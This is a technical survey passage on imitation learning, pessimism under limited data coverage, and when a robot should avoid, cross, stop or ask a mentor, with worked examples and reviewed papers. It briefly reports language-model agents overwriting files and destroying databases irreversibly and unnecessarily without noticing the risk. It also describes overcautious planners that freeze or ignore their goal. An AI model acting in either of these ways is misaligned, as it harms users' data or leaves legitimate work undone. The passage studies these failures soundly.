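Suppose a task lasts T steps, with a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the clone's average chance per step of choosing a different action from the expert, measured in the states the expert visited. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that, for a fixed ε, the clone's extra penalty compared with the expert can grow with the square of T.

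The argument follows the clone up to its first mistake. Until then, it drives exactly as the expert would, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t, the clone's error rate at that step. After the mistake, the clone may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. The mistake therefore adds at most T, and

extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t · T = T²ε,

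because the error rates add up to Tε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, out of a largest possible cost of 100. A clone can actually lose this much. Suppose it has a 10% chance of a mistake on the first step and makes no others in states the expert visited. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but if the first mistake ruins the whole drive, the expected extra cost is 10% of 100.

The bound improves if ε measures the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove this by comparing a series of mixed drives, in which the learner takes the first k steps and the expert takes the rest. Raising k by one changes only who acts at a single step. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.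 Each change then adds at most u times the learner's chance of an error at that step, and over T steps

extra cost ≤ uTε.

If the expert can always recover from a mistake with at most 1 unit of extra loss, the bound is Tε, or 0.1 in the example. If one wrong turn puts the robot in a ditch that even the expert can't leave, u can be as large as T and the bound is 10 again.

### Labelling the learner's own states

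To get a low error rate in the learner's own states, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell propose DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert's drives and train a policy on them.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

At the edge of the track, the expert would say to steer right, a correction the original drives never showed. After enough rounds of DAgger, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation. DAgger outperformed earlier methods, including some from the previous paper, in the racing game Super Tux Kart and in Super Mario Bros.

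The comparison between 10 and 0.1 makes DAgger look slightly better than it is. The ε in its guarantee is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected over the rounds, and those states may be harder to get right than the expert's. The guarantee also adds a constant that doesn't grow with T, and the number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to uT. The robot also has to make its mistakes before the expert can correct them, which is acceptable in a racing game but less so when a mistake could put a real robot in a ditch.

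### When cloning doesn't need the extra labels

For a long time, researchers took the T² bound as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that ordinary cloning can do better than the bound suggests if it minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the loss L(θ) given at the start for behaviour cloning. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's. If a drive's total reward is between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected loss after n demonstrations is at most

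8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

When each step is worth up to 1, R equals T, so the loss grows in proportion to T. The standard analysis, which counts wrong actions instead of using the logarithmic loss, adds another factor of T.

The improvement comes from counting errors by drive instead of by step. When T = 100, a clone that makes one mistake in every tenth drive has ε = 0.001, and so does a clone that gets all hundred steps wrong in one drive out of a thousand. The first departs from the expert in 10% of drives and the second in 0.1%, so their losses are at most 10 and 0.1. Foster and colleagues prove that the chance of departing from the expert somewhere in a drive is the same whether the expert or the learner is driving, so the analysis doesn't have to treat unfamiliar states separately. The T²ε bound is still correct for a given ε, but it can greatly overstate the loss.

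The result depends on the policy using the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical policies do. If each step has its own separate policy, the quadratic growth returns, and expert labels on the learner's states can help. The quadratic growth also returns in the worst case if the expert acts randomly, and labels don't remove it in that case. With shared parameters and a consistent expert, Foster and colleagues prove that no method, even one that queries the expert, can do better than growth proportional to T/n without further assumptions. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's loss, as a share of the total reward, didn't increase with the length of the task.

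### Why steering is harder than choosing

A learner that picks from a short list of actions can match the expert exactly, but a steering angle is continuous, so even an excellent clone will be off by a fraction of a degree at almost every step. Whether these small deviations fade or grow therefore matters more than whether they occur.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small errors can compound even when the vehicle is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially. They construct problems in which the vehicle is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, and the expert's policy is smooth and never random. A learner can achieve a small error on the expert's data, but if its policy is similarly smooth, its error when driving can grow like 1.05^T over T steps, up to a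 ceiling. That is a factor of about 130 after 100 steps.

The proof uses two possible vehicles, each with its own expert. Each expert's steering keeps their own vehicle stable but would make the other one unstable, and the recordings don't reveal which vehicle the learner has. Leaving the controls alone would keep either vehicle stable but wouldn't imitate either expert. The result covers any algorithm that learns only from the recordings, so inferring a reward instead of copying actions doesn't avoid the problem. Knowing how the vehicle responds would avoid it, because the learner could then restrict itself to policies that keep the vehicle stable.

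Simchowitz and colleagues also find ways round the result. One is to commit to several actions at a time before looking again, a common practice called action chunking. Another is to use a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise and can represent complicated random behaviour. On one of their constructed systems, the diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary cloning, and running 4 or 8 actions at a time reduced the drift further. (Random or zero control inputs eventually did better than every learned policy, because this system settles down if left alone.)

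Simple cloning avoids severe compounding of errors if the expert's drives are spread out enough around the usual path and the expert's control is smooth and stabilising. This supports adding examples from slightly displaced positions, as Dong and colleagues did on staircases. Without such data, every method that learns only from recordings can fail when the vehicle is unstable.

These are worst cases. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested also has continuous actions, but it showed no such growth. The theory shows that low error on the recordings doesn't guarantee good driving, but it doesn't show that most robots behave this badly.

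### The coverage ratio

Research on offline reinforcement learning has a standard measure of how well logged data cover a policy. Let d_π(s, a) be how often policy π visits a state and takes an action there, and d_D(s, a) how often that pair appears in the data. The coverage ratio is

C = max over (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a).

Hao and colleagues use this kind of ratio to decide whether a learned reward transfers to a new environment. Here it measures whether we can tell from the logs how good a policy is.

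Suppose a site has a dirt route, a grass route and a muddy route, and the logs contain 90 drives over dirt and 10 over grass. If each route is treated as a single action, the policy "always take the dirt" has a ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and "always take the grass" has a ratio of 10. The ratio is infinite for any policy that uses even one uncovered pair, however rarely. For a policy that takes the muddy route once in a thousand drives, the calculation divides 0.001 by 0.

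### What pessimistic values guarantee

Unlike the expert's recordings, these logs include the reward of each drive. A learner that picks the route with the highest estimated reward may choose one that did well by luck, or one whose estimate was extrapolated from other routes. A pessimistic learner subtracts a margin from each estimate, with a larger margin for routes that have less data.

Suppose the margin is 3/√m for a route with m logged drives, and the dirt and grass routes average −6 and −4. Subtracting the margin gives pessimistic values of −6.3 for dirt and −4.95 for grass, so the robot takes the grass. If the logs contained only one drive over grass, the grass route's value would be −7 and the robot would take the dirt. The muddy route has no logged drives, so it gets the lowest value on the scale.

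The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let V be a policy's true value, L its pessimistic value and b its margin, and suppose every estimate is within its margin of the truth. If the learner chooses π̂ because it has the highest L, then for any other policy π,

V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π) ≥ V(π) − 2b(π).

The learner therefore loses at most twice the margin of whichever policy we compare it with. If that policy always takes one route, the data contain n/C drives over that route, so the margin is 3√(C/n) and the loss is at most 6√(C/n). Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove a bound of this form for tasks with many steps, with extra factors for the number of states and the length of the task. The data need to cover only the policy used for comparison.

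Later methods apply the margin in different places. Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of actions outside the data, while MOPO and MOReL learn a model of the environment and penalise or avoid its uncertain predictions.

This kind of pessimism keeps the robot out of the mud more reliably than maximin planning over rewards. In the route example, the maximin planner crossed the mud because the reward for dirt was uncertain too. Here the logs include 90 measured rewards for dirt, so the margin for dirt is small and only the muddy route gets the worst value. But this method needs measured rewards, which an expert's demonstrations usually don't contain.

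### SafeQIL

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) apply pessimism to a case between the two. Their agent observes the task reward but not the safety costs, and it has demonstrations from a human who incurred none of those costs. It then trains in the environment. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability φ(s) that a state s came from the demonstrations rather than the agent's own driving.

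In states that look demonstrated, the agent learns from the task reward as usual. Elsewhere, SafeQIL makes two changes, both weighted by 1 − φ(s):

- **A penalty.** The agent receives log φ(s) instead of the task reward. This is −0.7 when φ(s) = 0.5 and −4.6 when φ(s) = 0.01.
- **A cap on value.** Training pushes Q(s, a) down whenever it exceeds the estimated value of a matching demonstrated state and action.

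The cap is soft, so an uncovered state can still exceed it. An action that leads back to demonstrated states can have a higher value than one that leads further away, because the task reward resumes there. This gives the agent a reason to return. (The paper's formula matches each state to the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one. The text describes the closest, so this is probably a slip.)

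Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks and trained every method with three random seeds. The table compares SafeQIL with the same learning algorithm without its safety terms. The human's cost was 0 in every task.

| Task | SafeQIL: reward | SafeQIL: cost | Unconstrained: reward | Unconstrained: cost | Human: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past obstacles | 5.27 | 34.22 | 27.47 | 49.15 | 11.39 |
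| Circle inside a boundary | 27.06 | 29.28 | 58.81 | 392.20 | 24.28 |
| Press buttons with a car | −3.81 | 70.11 | 19.49 | 299.27 | 14.11 |
| Push an object with a car | −0.62 | 57.20 | 1.50 | 245.36 | 7.46 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% in the first task and by 77% to 93% in the other three, but the cost never came close to zero. In three of the four tasks, SafeQIL had a higher cost and earned less reward than the human demonstrations. Methods that infer explicit constraints had mixed results. VICRL, for example, cut the cost of the circling task to 5.49 with nearly the same reward as SafeQIL, but had a higher cost than the unconstrained learner in the first task.

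Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that the penalty matters more than the cap. In the first task, the average cost rose from 34.22 to 44.99 without the penalty, but fell to 29.02 without the cap. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that the cap makes results more consistent, since the standard deviation between seeds was 2.71 with it and 14.03 without it, but three seeds are too few to be confident of that.

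More demonstrations generally worsened the balance between reward and cost. With eight times as many, SafeQIL's cost in the first task, measured at one standard deviation above the mean, was slightly higher than the unconstrained learner's. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the human's habits changed between recording sessions, so that the demonstrations paired similar states with conflicting actions. If so, the inconsistency in the extra recordings outweighed the useful coverage they added.

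### Why a cautious agent may not learn to return

Pessimism discourages an agent from leaving covered states, but a gust of wind or a slipping wheel can still push it out. The agent then has to get back, and staying on the expert's path gives it no practice at returning. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in agents that plan with a learned model of the environment. If the planner penalises uncertain predictions, the agent avoids the states where its model is poor, so it collects no data there and the model doesn't improve.

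Chen and colleagues express this with another coverage ratio, κ. For each state-action pair, they divide how often the agent visits it while recovering by how often the agent visits it in ordinary driving, and κ is the largest of these ratios. The model's average error during recovery is at most κ times its average error in ordinary driving. If some action at the edge of the track makes up 20% of recovery and 1% of ordinary driving, κ is at least 20. If ordinary driving never includes that action, there is no finite bound on the error during recovery.

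The RECON method trains a second policy, the explorer, to collect the missing data. The main policy's reward is D − 10U, where D measures how expert-like a step is and U measures how uncertain the model is about it. The explorer's reward is D + 10U·G, which favors uncertain steps only where G is high. G estimates whether the main policy could recover from the state the explorer would reach. To compute G, the program simulates the main policy for five steps from that state and checks whether any of the last three looks expert-like again. In a 500-step training episode, the explorer acts for 150 steps in short bursts. The finished agent uses only the main policy.

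Chen and colleagues compared RECON on eight simulated tasks with an earlier method that has the same cautious main policy but no explorer. In a maze where momentum carried the earlier agent into a wall, success rose from 41% to 100%, and from 30% to 100% when the experimenters delayed the agent's actions. But success at pressing a handle without any disturbance fell from 75% to 70%. An explorer that sought uncertainty without considering recovery did worse later in training, most clearly in the maze and in a running task.

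The explorer estimates recoverability with the same model it is trying to improve. Chen and colleagues found that these estimates correlated strongly with actual recovery, but they want more reliable ones for states far from the data. A model trained only on dirt might predict that the robot can drive straight out of deep mud, and the explorer would then enter it.

### Other ways to stay close or get back

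Taylor series imitation learning also prepares the learner for drift, without taking it off the expert's path. It trains the policy to match both the expert's action and how that action would change if the state changed slightly. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) uses it against drift caused by the policy's errors, adds a controller that counteracts disturbances from the environment, and tests the combination on a simulated drone. Taylor series imitation learning needs the derivatives of the expert's policy, which are available when the expert is an algorithm but not when it is a person with a joystick.

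A barrier function specifies when and how fast an agent must turn back. It assigns each state a number h(s), positive if the state is safe and negative if not, and requires

h(s′) ≥ h(s) − α(h(s)),

where s′ is the next state and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(h) = h/2, an agent at h = 1 may drop to 0.5 in one step, and one at 0.2 may drop only to 0.1. An agent at −1 has to get back to at least −0.5.

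In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) learned the barrier function h from recordings of the expert's states, without the actions. During training, they treated the expert's states as safe and the learner's as unsafe. They trained small robot cars in simulation with randomly placed obstacles, then ran each version 20 times on real hardware with new layouts.

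| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Learned policy with barrier | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Planner | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Planner with barrier | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The planner's result is the stronger evidence, because a car that rarely gets anywhere can also avoid collisions. The expert's data contained no obstacles, but the learner had encountered many in simulation, so the experiment doesn't show that a barrier can recognise a hazard from the expert's drives alone. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that the barrier may also rule out safe behaviour if the expert demonstrated only a few of the possible strategies.

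Safety measures can push a robot into states that the expert never demonstrated. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (Son, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot arm that uses proximity sensors to dodge people and objects. A dodge may leave the arm in a position that none of the demonstrations included, and the learned policy may then be unable to resume the task. Demonstrations of the task alone don't show how to resume it from there, so the researchers collected data while their own controller made the arm dodge real obstacles, and a person guided the arm back whenever it couldn't resume by itself. A model trained on these recordings predicts where each possible sequence of actions would lead. When the arm is too far from any demonstrated state, the program favours sequences that bring it closer to one. The arm completed its task in 91.3% of trials with various obstacles.

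## When to avoid, when to cross and when to ask

If the detector correctly flags the strip ahead as mud, the robot can drive through it, go around it over dirt, or ask someone who knows the ground. The best choice depends on how likely the mud is to do harm, how bad the harm would be, and how much time or effort the alternatives would take.

### What each choice costs

Let q be the probability that the mud is harmful, H the loss if the robot crosses harmful mud, D the extra cost of the detour, and c the cost of a question. Crossing costs qH on average and the detour costs D. If the answer is reliable and arrives in time, asking costs

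c + qD,

because the robot always pays for the question but takes the detour only if the mud is harmful. The table uses H = 1,000, D = 10 and c = 2.

| Probability of harm, q | Cross | Go round | Ask | Cheapest | Cheapest without a helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 2.01 | Cross | Cross |
| 0.5% | 5 | 10 | 2.05 | Ask | Cross |
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 2.5 | Ask | Go round |
| 90% | 900 | 10 | 11 | Go round | Go round |

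Without a helper, the robot should cross if q is below D/H, which is 1% here. The same rule gave the limit of about 4% in the Bayesian version of the route example, where D was 4 and H was 98. With a helper, the robot should ask if q is between c/(H − D), or about 0.2%, and 1 − c/D, or 80%. Below that range it should cross, and above it, take the detour.

This wide range helps because the demonstrations don't supply q. A designer who can't tell whether q is 0.5% or 5% doesn't know whether an unaided robot should cross, but a robot that can ask should do so in either case.

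An answer is worth most when crossing and going round have the same expected penalty. At q = 1%, that penalty is 10 for both, and with the correct answer the robot's average penalty would be only 0.1. The answer is therefore worth 9.9, and the robot should never ask if the penalty for asking is higher than that.

A strict worst-case planner would never ask, however small the penalty for asking. If the mud is harmful, asking and then going round carries a total penalty of 12, compared with 10 for going straight round. Minimising the largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight, as Lazzati and Metelli do, favours asking. Asking is never more than 2 worse than that choice, whereas the detour can be 10 worse and crossing 990 worse.

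### When avoiding is the safe default

If nobody can answer, the detour is better when D < qH. The designer rarely knows q well, so avoidance is a safe default only if this inequality holds for almost any plausible q, which means that D must be tiny compared with H. That requires an alternative that the expert's data covers, a possible harm that is large or irreversible, and little to gain from crossing, since any gain the robot misses counts towards D. In the example, going round harmless mud wastes 10, while crossing harmful mud is 990 worse than taking the detour.

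Irreversible harm is a large loss because it includes the value of all the work the robot would have done later. If each job is worth 5 and the robot had 200 jobs left, losing the robot means losing 1,000, not counting the price of a replacement.

Irreversible harm also stops the robot from learning by trial. Suppose instead that harmful mud costs 1,000 in towing and repairs, but the robot then works normally and knows to avoid mud. With a 5% chance that the mud is harmful, a single trial costs 50 on average, and the robot has only a 5% chance of needing detours afterwards. If it expects to meet the same kind of mud six times or more, trying it once is cheaper than always going round.

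Brown and colleagues' comparison of a car with a vacuum cleaner tests these conditions. For a vacuum cleaner on an unfamiliar floor pattern, H, the harm from a jammed brush, might be 5, and D, the loss from leaving a patch of floor dirty, might be 1. It should clean the patch unless the chance of harm is above 20%. A car that meets an unknown object could kill someone, so H is very large, but the covered alternative is less certain to be safe. Changing lanes is safe only if the next lane is free, and braking hard is safe only if the driver behind can stop. The car has to compare two risks, and a rule that ignores the risk of braking will make it brake too often.

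A route that stays within the expert's coverage can also be too long for the task. A path 63% longer, like the one in Ellis and colleagues' simulated village, may be acceptable for a patrol robot but not for one carrying blood to a hospital.

One condition for avoiding unfamiliar terrain is that there is little to gain from crossing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a pot of gold, which a cautious robot would avoid, doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a robot that crosses an unfamiliar patch has a 5% chance of losing 1,000 and a 5% chance of gaining 1,000. The average result of crossing is then zero, while the detour loses 10, so a robot that maximises its average result crosses, with a 5% risk of ruin. A cautious robot takes the detour and never finds the gold. A robot that asks first, and then crosses unless the patch is harmful, gains 47.5 on average.

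The same conditions apply to software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a chatbot's wrong answer can usually be corrected, whereas an agent may delete a record, send a message or make a payment. The damage then includes every later step that builds on the mistake.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines 2,518 runs by long-horizon agents. Of the unsafe actions it identifies, 75% were irreversible and essentially all were unnecessary for the task. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. In most of these cases, the agent should have avoided the action by default, because the harm was permanent and the agent had little or nothing to gain.

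But in 97% of cases the agent acted without acknowledging any risk, and an agent that doesn't recognize a risk has no reason to apply the rule. Noticing a mistake afterwards made little difference to whether agents recovered from it. In software engineering tasks, agents recovered from their first mistake 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed it, and in computer-use tasks the rates were 18% and 16%. This suggests that agents have to check before they act.

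### When stopping does harm

If there is no detour, the usual fallback is to stop, as the simulated car did at the intersection in Lindner and colleagues' study. But stopping on a real street can cause harm.

Roboticists call the general difficulty the freezing robot problem, a name Trautman and Krause gave it in 2010 in work on robots moving through crowds. If a planner treats every pedestrian's path as uncertain and must keep clear of them all, a dense enough crowd leaves it no acceptable path, so the robot freezes. More caution would have made the problem worse. Their remedy was a better model of people, which predicted that people and robots make room for each other.

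Several driverless taxis caused traffic jams when a storm flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November 2026 (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). One Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole on Oak Street and blocked one of the only passable lanes (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). Driving into deep water could have been much worse, but stopping there delayed everyone behind the car. A planner that accounts only for the risk to its own vehicle would ignore that delay.

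If the earlier example has no detour, the robot also has to weigh the penalty for stopping, S. Consider the same unfamiliar patch in two places, with q = 5% and H = 1,000, so that crossing it has an expected penalty of 50. In an empty car park, S might be 1, so the robot should stop. In the last open lane of a busy street, perhaps with an ambulance in the queue, S might be 100, so the robot should cross unless it can get help quickly.

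A fleet operator can take cars off the road before stopping them would block traffic. The Machine Record's incident registry entry *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* records that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before it paused the service at around 11 a.m. By parking cars early, Waymo avoided having to choose between driving them through water and blocking a lane, the only options left for cars still on the road when the streets flooded.

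Waymo's cars also made the opposite error in 2026. In June, the company recalled almost 4,000 of them because the software could fail to recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), which cites the US road-safety regulator. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars in San Francisco and Phoenix had driven into closed zones, in some cases past ramp-closure signs. In November, the company issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

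Making the cars generally more cautious would not fix both errors. A car that fails to recognise a closed ramp has nothing to trigger its caution there. The car that has stopped for floodwater needs a better place to stop, or someone to tell it which lane is passable.

### What a mentor can guarantee

In some theoretical work, the agent has a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose an action on request. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to many world-models, which are programs that predict observations and rewards. The agent selects models, from most to least probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. A larger β makes the agent more pessimistic.

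The agent decides whether to ask the mentor by sampling a world-model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, then calculating how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking falls to 0. They also prove a safety result about any event E that has never happened, such as driving into mud, as long as a program of limited complexity could detect it. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

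(1 − β) / w_E.

Here w_E is the prior probability of a world-model that matches the real world until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The proof relies on the fact that, until E happens, no observation can favor the true model over this one. If β is high enough, this model therefore stays in the set the agent plans for, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then takes some other action or, if every action has a worst-case value of 0, asks the mentor. The maximin robot in the route example crossed the mud because the detour looked even worse, whereas this agent would ask if both routes had a worst-case value of 0.

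The main advantage of the result is that the designer never has to describe E. But strong protection requires extreme pessimism. If w_E is one in a thousand, limiting the risk to 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999. The result also applies to harmless and valuable events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave the pot of gold to the mentor. And once the mentor has driven through mud, even on a dry day, the theorem no longer protects against entering mud. It could still protect against entering wet mud, because that is a different event.

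This agent can outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. However, the guarantees require the true world and the true mentor to be among the models the agent considers. The performance results apply only in the long run and put no bound on how many questions the agent asks first, and the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

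Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how many questions an agent must ask a mentor to stay safe, without using Bayesian inference. The agent makes T decisions, each with some chance of catastrophe, and learns only from the mentor's answers. They first prove that, in the worst case, if the share of decisions an agent asks about falls to zero as T grows, that agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

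The construction divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, only one of two actions is completely safe, and learning which one reveals nothing about the other sections. Suppose there are a million decisions and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 100 questions. It has to guess in at least 99% of the sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. With the smoothness constant set to 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but over a million decisions the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

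The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues write the second assumption, local generalization, as

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, π is the mentor's policy, and x and x′ are two situations. Using the mentor's answer from x′ in situation x therefore adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them.

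The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to propose an action. It then finds the nearest situation in which it asked for help because the scene was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action. If that situation is too far away, the agent asks the mentor for help. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each mistake. The agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's then goes to 0 as T grows, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks for help.

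The robot has one feature each for dirt, grass and mud, so a muddy state is at a distance of √2, or about 1.4, from any state on dirt. With three features and a million decisions, the threshold in the later version of the algorithm is about 0.03. The robot asks because the distance is above this threshold.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) require the agent to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, since a robot can easily avoid catastrophe by never doing anything useful. In their example, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and no agent can tell which is which without help. Some earlier definitions of success measure an agent's performance only from the state it ends up in, so an agent that picked the wrong action would still count as successful. Plaut and colleagues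 instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards. They prove that the agent's average loss per step and its rate of asking for help both go to 0, even when it can't undo its mistakes.

The number of questions can still be very large. Ignoring constants, the agent asks on a share T^(−1/(2n+2)) of its decisions, where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of features. Over a million decisions, this is 18% with 3 features, 53% with 10 and 87% with 50. These figures are for an agent that starts with no data, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial dataset could reduce them considerably. For the robot, the expert's drives would already cover dirt, so it would mostly need to ask about mud.

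Both papers assume that the agent can measure unfamiliarity perfectly, which no detector can do. Their guarantees also compare the agent with the mentor, so they are worth little if the mentor is reckless. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application.

### Choosing what to ask for

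A new demonstration can settle many crossings, while asking at the edge of the mud settles only one. If the robot expects ten similar patches of mud, going round them all carries a total penalty of 100. If a single demonstration carries a penalty of 20 and shows whether this kind of mud is harmful, the robot only has to go round the patches when it is. With a 5% chance that the mud is harmful, the average total penalty is 20 + 0.05 × 100, or 25.

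A demonstration is informative only if the expert faces a hard enough choice. Suppose the expert crosses 2 steps of mud rather than take 20 steps of dirt. With ε = 0.5 and d = −0.5, this shows only that 2u ≥ −10.5, which every allowed mud weight satisfies. The safest request is to give the expert the robot's own choice, between 6 extra steps of dirt and 2 of mud. If the expert crosses, then 2u ≥ 6d − 0.5, so crossing is at most 0.5 worse than the detour. If the expert goes round, the detour is at most 0.5 worse than crossing. Either way, the robot learns what to do, to within the slack. Villin and colleagues' method automates the choice of which demonstration to request.

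The designer can also ask about rewards directly. Active inverse reward design, an earlier method, shows a person several possible reward functions and asks which would lead to the best behaviour in one training environment. It picks the questions that should reduce its uncertainty most. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends the method to batches of environments that the agent meets after deployment. The person answers each query separately for every environment in the batch, and the updated probabilities of the reward functions carry over to the next batch. The agent plans cautiously until it is confident.

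Liampas tested this on 12 × 12 gridworlds. The table gives the number of answers needed, which is the number of queries times the number of environments per batch.

| Method | Environments per batch | Queries needed | Answers needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 1 | about 50 | about 50 | Near-optimal, reward never found exactly |
| 4 batches, up to 5 queries each | 5 | 6 | 30 | Reward found |
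| 11 batches, 1 query each | 5 | 3 | 15 | Reward found |
| Larger batches, up to 3 queries each | 10 | 1 | 10 | Reward found |
| New features in every batch | 5 | about 8 | about 40 | Optimal performance |

Variety helped more than repetition here too. The last row appears to show that the agent can quickly learn about unseen features, but after 40 answers it shouldn't yet have known the weights of the last features. That experiment had six batches with two queries each, so 40 answers take the agent only to the end of the fourth batch, before those features had appeared.

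A likely explanation is that the agent was choosing from a fixed set of candidate rewards. If only one candidate matches the weights of the familiar features, an agent that finds it also learns the weights of features it has never encountered. A real designer has no such list, so an agent in the real world would probably need more answers.

The person was also simulated by a program that knew the true reward. A real person would have to compare the behaviour that several reward functions produce, which is much harder. Liampas tried to reduce the work by asking for one answer per batch, but the probabilities then did not converge on a reward.

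An agent that can ask questions still has to plan cautiously, because it asks about a batch after it has already met the new terrain. The best planner Liampas tried subtracts the variance of the reward from its average. When the agent knew little about the new features, this roughly halved the variance of the outcome compared with planning for the average.

This is the simpler formula from Hahami and colleagues with κ = 0.5, so it is also far too cautious about rare, large losses. Liampas calls a milder form of this problem "blindness to success", in which the agent ignores its goal and stays where its reward estimates are certain. In an extreme case, it might choose a known harmful action over one with an uncertain effect.

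### Helpers who are absent, slow or wrong

Asking had a low expected penalty at the start of this section because the helper always answered correctly and in time. If q is again 5%, the other penalties are unchanged, and the helper wrongly calls harmful mud safe with probability m, the expected penalty for asking is 2.5 + 49.5m. When the helper misses one harmful patch in ten, this is about 7.5, still less than the penalty for the detour. When it misses more than about 15%, the robot should take the detour without asking.

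A helper who knows no more about mud than the robot does is worse than no helper. Asking results in a penalty of 52 if the helper always tells the robot to cross, and 12 if the helper always tells it to go round. Experience with a different kind of vehicle can also mislead a helper.

When the robot asks its helper for guidance, "What would you do here?" is probably a safer question than "Is my plan all right?" Cohen and Hutter warn that a person supervising an agent may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if that person would never carry it out. Choosing an action oneself requires less foresight than spotting the flaw in an unfamiliar plan.

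An absent helper matters less if the robot has a good fallback. If the robot goes around whenever nobody answers, asking is worthwhile even when 3 out of 4 questions go unanswered. If it treats silence as permission to cross, it loses most of the benefit of asking, and asking is no longer worthwhile once more than about 15% of questions go unanswered.

Slow answers do the most harm where waiting carries a high penalty. If the penalty for blocking a lane is 5 a minute, a ten-minute wait adds up to 50, as much as the average penalty for crossing. The robot should therefore ask before it reaches the lane, or first move somewhere it can wait harmlessly. Cars in a fleet also tend to need help at the same time, because a storm that floods one street usually floods others. An operator with enough helpers for an average day could have too few during a storm.

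Constant questions can make an agent useless in some settings. If a robot asks on 5% of its steps and each answer takes as long as 20 steps, it keeps one helper permanently busy and saves no labour compared with having the helper drive. At 0.1%, the same person could look after up to 50 robots. The negative result by Plaut and colleagues implies that in some environments the rate of questions can never fall this way, because each new situation is unrelated to the last. Roads and building sites are probably more regular than that, but a designer can check by measuring whether the robot asks less often as it gains experience. If it doesn't, raising the detector's threshold would reduce the questions only by letting the robot guess more often.
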